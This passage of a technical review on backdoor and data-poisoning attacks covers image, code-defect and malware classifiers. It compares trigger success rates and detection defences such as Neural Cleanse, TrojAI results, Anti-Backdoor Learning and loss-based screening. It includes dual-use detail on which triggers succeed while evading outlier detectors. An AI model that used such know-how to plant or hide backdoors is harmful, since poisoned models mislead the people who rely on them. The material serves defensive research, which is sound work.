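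With a single poisoned CIFAR-10 image out of 50,000 and a change of 10 brightness levels per pixel, the attack succeeded on 74.41% of test images, averaged over five runs. Raising the change to 15 levels at test time increased the success rate to 95.87%. A clean model gave the target label to only about 5% of images with the same trigger, so nearly all of the success came from poisoning, and the clean model's predictions would not have indicated how strong the trigger is.

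The attack's success rate depends on the setting. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack needed a stronger trigger and 520 poisoned images, or 40% of the target class, to reach 83.76% success. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, success ranged from 98.83% on a DenseNet-121 to 35.77% on a small Vision Transformer. The Fisher ratio is the same for both networks because it doesn't depend on the victim's network.

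One pattern's success also doesn't show that the score can rank other patterns. Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, all at the same strength and with 20 poisoned images each. The table gives the sum of squared neighbour differences for the five patterns that fit the formula, calculated here for a 32-by-32 image. The *β* term is the same for all five.

| Pattern | Sum of squared neighbour differences | Attack success rate |
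|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 7,936 | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of two-by-two blocks | 3,840 | 33.93% |
| Random black and white pixels | about 3,968 | 4.15% |

The score correctly ranks the checkerboard first, but it is almost the same for the other four triggers, even though their success rates range from 4% to 84%. A convolutional network may detect a regular pattern more easily than a random one because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. The Fisher ratio does not account for this.

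The researchers also estimated *Σ* from all 50,000 training images instead of using the neighbour assumption, but this didn't solve the problem. They searched for the pattern with the highest Fisher ratio. The resulting pattern succeeded 93.48% of the time when all three colour channels had to change together, but only 10.23% of the time when each channel could change separately. Searching the channels separately can reach a ratio at least as high, so a higher ratio does not reliably mean a better trigger. Some rare colour combinations are apparently easy to separate statistically but hard for a network to learn.

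### What a fair test would need

A fair test of the clean model's loss would use more triggers than any of these studies did. With 30 triggers, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73, so the true relationship could be weak or quite strong. With 100, the interval narrows to about 0.34 to 0.63. Rank correlation suits the question better than Pearson correlation, which assumes a straight-line relationship and can depend heavily on a few extreme losses. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the share of trigger pairs that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.5 means that it orders three quarters of the pairs correctly.

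Each trigger needs several training runs, with different starting weights and different poisoned images, because chance differences between runs can hide a real relationship between the loss and the success rate. If chance accounts for half of the variation in success rates when each trigger has one run, even a perfect predictor of a trigger's average success rate would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured rates. Averaging five runs per trigger would raise the correlation to 0.91.

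The triggers should also be equally strong. Abad and colleagues found that a patch's size affects success more than the poisoning rate does. Larger or stronger triggers also tend to change a clean model's loss more, so mixing strengths can be misleading. In Yu and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between loss and success is 0.38 when their two strengths are pooled, but 0.20 at one strength and −0.67 at the other, so most of the apparent relationship comes from comparing weak triggers with strong ones.

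Equal strength has no single definition, though. A three-by-three patch can change 27 colour values by up to 255 levels each, while a faint pattern might change all 3,072 values by 10. The pattern's largest change is then about 25 times smaller than the patch's, but its overall size (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is only 2.4 times smaller. Patches and whole-image patterns therefore need separate rankings, or a test that controls for both measures of size.

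Ranking triggers is useful only at a poisoning rate where their success rates differ. At 5%, nearly all the attacks in the LFBA comparison succeeded almost every time, so their order means little. With too little poisoning, many attacks almost always fail. When Yang and colleagues used 20 poisoned images and a limit of 10 brightness levels, four of the seven competing attacks they tested under that limit succeeded less than 1% of the time. One of these, the sinusoidal stripes, reached 92.5% with 500 images and its usual, stronger trigger.

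Testing at a single intermediate poisoning rate isn't enough either, because triggers can rank differently at different rates. In the defect-detection experiments by Ye and colleagues, an unusual way of writing loops succeeded 59% of the time at 1% poisoning, compared with 13% for variable names in the style of "myName". At 5% poisoning, the variable names succeeded more often, at 94% compared with 81%. No score that ignores the poisoning rate can match both orders. A test could use several rates, or record how many poisoned examples each trigger needs to reach 50% success.

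The tester should report each trigger's success rate on the clean model beside its final success rate, then correlate the loss separately with the final rate and with the share of failures that poisoning removes. If only the final rate correlates strongly with the loss, the loss is a poor predictor of learnability. The test should include both target-label and true-label loss, since the arguments for them lead to different choices of trigger.

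Finally, a useful measure has to outperform simple alternatives, such as ranking triggers by size, and it has to identify the best triggers. For a tester with enough computing power for three full training runs, what matters is how far the best of the measure's top three falls short of the best trigger overall, not how the measure orders the worst ones. On defect detection, this shortfall was zero because Trigger Sensitivity's top three included the most successful of the fifteen triggers.

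## What can defenders do with the measure?

Defenders can use a clean classifier's loss to choose triggers for testing a defence, to search a trained model for a backdoor, and to screen training data for poisoned examples. The last two uses are harder because the defender doesn't know the trigger and may not have a clean model.

### Choosing triggers to test a defence

A researcher with a new defence could test it on the triggers with the lowest target-label loss on a clean model. Many of these would make strong attacks, but the set would leave out every neutral trigger, including the BadNets patch and the checkerboard.

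Some published tests have the opposite gap. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against the BadNets patch, the Blended attack, WaNet and Input-Aware, which uses a neural network to generate a different trigger for each image. On clean models, these triggers succeeded about as often as chance, so the results don't show how the defences would cope with a trigger that already pushes a clean model towards the target label.

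The researcher can cover both kinds by measuring how much each candidate trigger changes a clean model's loss on the target label. A change of less than about 0.7 in either direction (a factor of two in the target label's probability) could count as neutral. The test set should include both neutral triggers and triggers that lower the loss by more than that. The researcher also needs to check the neutral triggers, for example with a brief training run on poisoned data, and leave out any that networks hardly learn.

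The two groups also need different baselines, since even a perfect defence can't remove a positive trigger's success on a clean model. A fairer score is the share of the poisoning's effect that the defence removes:

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose a defence reduces the success rate of Huang and colleagues' positive trigger to 80% and that of the BadNets patch to 20%. It has removed about four fifths of the poisoning's effect in both cases, although it seems to have failed against the positive trigger. Poisoning had raised the positive trigger's success rate from 75% on a clean model to 99.9%, and the patch's from 0.5% to 99.9%.

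### Neural Cleanse

A defender who downloads a trained model has to find out whether it contains a trigger. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues use trigger inversion, which searches for a small trigger that gives a low loss instead of measuring the loss for a known trigger.

The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled images. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

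$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

For one class *t*, the search looks for the smallest mask that makes the model assign images from all other classes to *t*. It amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{target}}(m,\Delta)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

where *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The target-label loss here comes from the suspect model, which may contain a backdoor.

The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the resulting triggers. If nine classes of a CIFAR-10 classifier need patterns of 60 to 110 pixels but "bird" needs only 8, the model probably has a backdoor with "bird" as its target label. If an attacker trained the model to respond to a three-by-three patch, those nine pixels are enough to turn any image into a "bird", so the smallest pattern can't be larger than that. For a class without a backdoor, the pattern has to overcome the real features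 of trucks, frogs and ships, which should take more pixels.

Because the method looks for an outlier, it assumes that most classes have no backdoor. The extended version of BadNets that gives every class its own patch would make all the patterns small, so none would stand out. The method could also miss a faint trigger that covers the whole image, such as one that imitates a reflection in glass (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023, *Pick your Poison*). Even if the search recovered that trigger perfectly, its mask could be too large to be flagged as suspicious.

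### Low-loss patterns in clean models

A pattern with a low target-label loss doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Neural Cleanse minimises the same loss that is used to find universal adversarial perturbations, which also exist in clean models. When Lukas and Kerschbaum ran it on CIFAR-10, it found a pattern that almost always made the model predict "airplane", a class that nobody had poisoned. The pattern itself looked like an airplane.

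The TrojAI programme, run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tested whether such patterns are as small and reliable as planted triggers in traffic-sign classifiers. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how its researchers optimised patches against both clean and poisoned models. They placed patches of three sizes either on the sign or in the background, and repeated each search five times. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it, much like the polygons used as triggers in many of the poisoned models.

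Large background patches, 48 pixels wide in a 256-by-256 image, had consistently high success rates on both clean and poisoned models. The model apparently treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. The median success rate for 16-pixel background patches was typically below 20%. Small patches on the sign did better on average, and a few reached very high rates, but only on poisoned models.

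In many of the few cases where a small sign patch succeeded more than 80% of the time on a poisoned model, the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. When the search started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent images to that trigger's target label. For other starting classes, 18% sent images to the target label of some planted trigger. After the researchers removed patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, success rates on clean and poisoned models looked similar. None of the remaining small sign patches appears to have passed 80%, whereas planted triggers nearly always worked.

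A patch also needed the right content. Small squares that showed random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost never succeeded more than 10% of the time. Plain black squares on the sign sometimes did better, but optimised patches always had the highest success rates.

These results support considering a pattern's size and reliability together. A large pattern with a low loss is weak evidence of a backdoor, while a small one that works almost every time is much stronger. However, many of the classifiers were trained to resist adversarial changes, which may have made natural patches less effective than they would be on an ordinary model.

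Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses don't seem to have interfered with the programme's scores for backdoor detectors. But the traffic-sign round was a poor place to look for such interference, because only one of its 108 clean models was suspicious, which they define as misjudged by at least half of the competing teams. In most other rounds, some of which used language models, the share was between 4% and 14%. Suspicious models had often received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, though not in every round. Nobody has yet established whether they contain unusually effective natural triggers.

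Despite these false alarms, the report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Methods that examined only a model's weights were faster but became much less effective on large models.

### Comparing the suspect model with a repaired copy

Lukas and Kerschbaum use a second model to rule out natural patterns. They copy the suspect model and try to repair the copy with a small set of trusted images. The repair keeps the copy's weights close to the original's and its predictions accurate on the trusted images, but changes its internal features as much as possible. This should weaken anything the trusted images don't support, such as a response to a trigger.

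Then, for each class *c*, they search for a pattern *T* that fools the suspect model but not the copy. For an image *x* with real label *y*, the search minimises

$$\ell_{\text{suspect}}(x\oplus T,\,c)+\ell_{\text{repaired}}(x\oplus T,\,y)$$

where ⊕ means adding the pattern to the image. This combines the suspect model's target-label loss with the repaired copy's true-label loss. The two models are nearly identical, so most natural patterns should fool both.

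Using the probabilities from the earlier example, suppose the feathery texture gives "bird" a probability of 0.60 and "truck" 0.30 on both models. The two losses add up to 1.71. A planted patch might give "bird" a probability of 0.99 on the suspect model and "truck" 0.95 on the repaired copy. Those losses total only 0.06, so the search would rank the patch above the texture.

COMBAT uses the same pair of losses to create triggers that a clean model ignores. A method that searches for such triggers is well suited to detecting neutral ones, but it could miss a positive trigger that still fools the repaired copy. It could also miss a neutral trigger if the repair fails, because the copy would then respond to it too.

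The search ends by scoring each class on how differently the two models respond to the pattern. The published pseudocode seems to contain a mistake in this score. It subtracts the copy's accuracy on the real labels from the pattern's success on the suspect model. A planted trigger should score high, but one that succeeds 99% of the time on the suspect model and leaves the copy 95% accurate would score only 4 points. Subtracting the share of images that the copy assigns to the target label would give it a high score.

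The repair used 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10, about 500 images, and 2.5% on ImageNet. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that it removed every existing poisoning attack they tested while reducing accuracy by at most two percentage points. Attackers who could also change the model's weights directly were more successful at evading both detection and repair.

### Do other triggers survive the repair?

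A defender who has recovered a trigger can train the model to ignore it by fine-tuning on triggered images with their correct labels. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that this may stop the recovered trigger from working without removing the backdoor. They argue that poisoning teaches the network to treat a region of its feature space as the target class, and that many different changes to an image can move its features into that region.

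To find such alternative triggers, they average the network's features over clean images and over triggered ones, and treat the difference between the two averages as the backdoor's direction. They then change each image slightly so that the target-label loss falls and the features move in that direction. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after the network is repaired with one of two methods. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a clean network's attention patterns.

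| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The original triggers' success rates mostly fall to about chance, while the alternatives still work most of the time. Fine-tuning on the original trigger with correct labels gives a similar result but does not fully remove Input-Aware triggers.

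But Abad, Franch and colleagues report testing only the original triggers on clean models, not the alternatives. The alternative triggers are computed separately for each image using the model under attack, and ordinary adversarial perturbations made this way can fool clean models too. The patterns of Huang and colleagues often fooled clean models even though they came from a different network. Some or all of the alternative triggers' success after repair could therefore be due to ordinary adversarial weakness.

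Their main evidence against this is that the alternative triggers move the features in the backdoor's direction. But the search explicitly rewards that movement, so we would expect to see it even if the model could make the mistake without it. An ordinary targeted attack, which only lowers the target-label loss, succeeded on 98.18% of images against the model with the BadNets backdoor. Running both searches on a clean model with the same limits would show how much of the success depends on the backdoor.

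The study rules out detecting a backdoor by changing images to cause any mistake at all, because the backdoored models then rarely chose the target label. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, the model chose it for only about 1% of images. A defender therefore has to lower the loss for each label separately, as Neural Cleanse does.

### Screening training data with a clean model

A defender who controls the training can try to remove poisoned examples before they do harm. For dirty-label poisoning, the defender can measure a trusted clean model's loss on each training image, using the image's given label. A mislabelled image, such as a truck labelled "bird", should have a high loss.

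The table applies this test to the earlier examples. The test flags any image with a loss above 3.0, which means the clean model gives the supplied label a probability below 5%.

| Training image | Supplied label | Loss on that label | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with corner patch | Bird | 4.61 | Yes |
| Truck with stripes | Bird | 6.91 | Yes |
| Truck with feathery texture | Bird | 0.51 | No |
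| Bird with corner patch | Bird | about 0.05 | No |
| Truck without a trigger, mislabelled by accident | Bird | about 4.6 | Yes |

This kind of screening misses the texture's false labels because the texture already makes the clean model predict "bird". For the same reason, it misses the false labels of any trigger with a low target-label loss, but not those of a neutral trigger.

The bird with a patch goes undetected because its label is correct and the clean model still recognises the bird. The same applies to Narcissus, which is designed to make birds look even more like birds. Clean-label attacks that make the poisoned images hard to recognise, such as the combined trigger of Yu and colleagues, would be easier to detect.

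Accidental label errors are the other difficulty. The patch doesn't affect the clean model's prediction, so a truck with the patch and the label "bird" gets the same loss as a truck labelled "bird" by accident. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains 75 poisoned images and 500 ordinary label errors. Even if a test flagged only these 575 images, just 13% of them would be poisoned. If it also flagged every image that a 95% accurate model gets wrong, it would add about 2,500 correctly labelled images, and only about 2.5% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

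It helps to examine each label separately, because the poisoned images all have the same label. If the 500 accidental errors are spread evenly over ten classes, 50 of them are labeled "bird", along with the 75 poisoned images. An unusually large number of errors under one label would give the defender a reason to look for a common pattern.

The trusted model may also be poor, because a defender with enough trusted data to train a good one has less need for the untrusted data. Turner and colleagues trained theirs on only about a thousand trusted images, and their version of this test missed most of the poisoned images.

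### Using the loss of the model being trained

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) track the model's loss while it trains on the suspect data, so they need no trusted model. They treat a low loss as the warning sign, because a model that has learned the trigger may soon have a very low loss on a mislabelled truck, while a clean model has a high loss on the same image.

Li and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training data each time. In the first few passes through the data, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. They conclude that the loss falls faster for stronger attacks. The three attacks with slower falls did have the lowest success rates, but two of them still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Most of the evidence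 for the link therefore comes from one attack, which succeeded 88.5% of the time.

The slower fall that Wu and colleagues saw with the BadNets patch may come from random cropping and flipping, which the 2021 attacks did not use.

Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't work. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 left in the data. After about 20 passes, many clean images also have a low loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap during the first 20 passes, by replacing each image's loss *ℓ* with

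$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell$$

where the threshold *γ* is 0.5. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images tend to stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones drop well below it because the model learns them so quickly.

The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, training lowers the loss on the other images and raises it on the 1%, so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label. This can work even if many poisoned images remain in the rest of the data, since they all depend on the same link.

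The method cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%, while the best of three other defences cut it to 20.40%. Accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than without a defence. When the data contained no poison, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

The defense worked less well against triggers that blend into the whole image. The Blended attack still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on traffic signs. Li and colleagues suggest that such triggers resemble patterns found in clean images. With 70% of the data poisoned, the Blended attack succeeded 62% of the time and an attack with varying triggers succeeded 69% of the time, though a dataset with that much poisoned data is unsuitable for training anyway.

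Very low poisoning rates are a more realistic concern. If a defender sets aside 1% of CIFAR-10, which is 500 images, and an attacker has poisoned only 75, at least 425 of the images set aside are clean. The main experiments used at least 10% poisoning, so they don't test this case. A trigger that the model learns late, such as the patches in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, which took about 70 passes, would probably escape too. Lukas and Kerschbaum noted in 2023 that researchers had tested training-time defences only on datasets of fewer than 100,000 images.

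### Strong triggers that are easy to find

If models learn strong triggers faster, an attacker may have to choose between a trigger that works well and one that is hard to detect. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in malware classifiers. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless training files, whose labels stay correct, so that malware with the same trigger later passes as harmless.

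A trigger here is a set of values for 17 or 19 of the features that describe a file. The researchers kept the features fixed and compared ways of choosing the values. They poisoned 1% of the data and measured how many of the poisoned files a standard outlier detector, Isolation Forest, caught. The table shows the results when the attack used harmless files that resembled malware. The attack success rates are from models trained before any files were removed.

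| How the values were chosen | Success, 2018 data | Poison caught, 2018 data | Success, 2024 data | Poison caught, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.94% | 100.00% | 99.14% | 100.00% |
| Frequency and low influence on a clean model | 98.87% | 99.71% | 99.04% | 100.00% |
| Values that push a clean model towards "harmless" | 88.74% | 98.63% | 93.39% | 99.01% |
| Low influence, and found together in real files | 79.33% | 1.13% | 98.85% | 10.34% |
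| Values near the top of their usual range | 93.74% | 6.33% | 92.73% | 29.09% |
| Values typical of harmless files | 42.66% | 0.00% | 67.19% | 0.00% |

The strongest triggers were nearly always caught, so removing the flagged files would probably stop those attacks. But on the 2024 data, one method kept a success rate of almost 99% even though the detector caught only a tenth of the poisoned files. Two other detectors gave broadly the same ranking, although both caught fewer of the rare values and one caught more of the less conspicuous values.

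Utomo and colleagues did not use cross-entropy to choose the values, so the closest equivalent to a low target-label loss is the row with values that push a clean model towards "harmless". These triggers succeeded less often than those with little influence on a clean model, and the detector caught nearly all of both. Detection depended far more on whether the values occurred together in real files, which a clean classifier's loss doesn't measure.

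The choice of files also mattered. When the attack used randomly chosen harmless files from the 2024 data, no method succeeded more than 18% of the time. The study is a limited guide to real attacks because it used one type of classifier and changed only the recorded features. It did not check whether a program could contain the triggers and still work.
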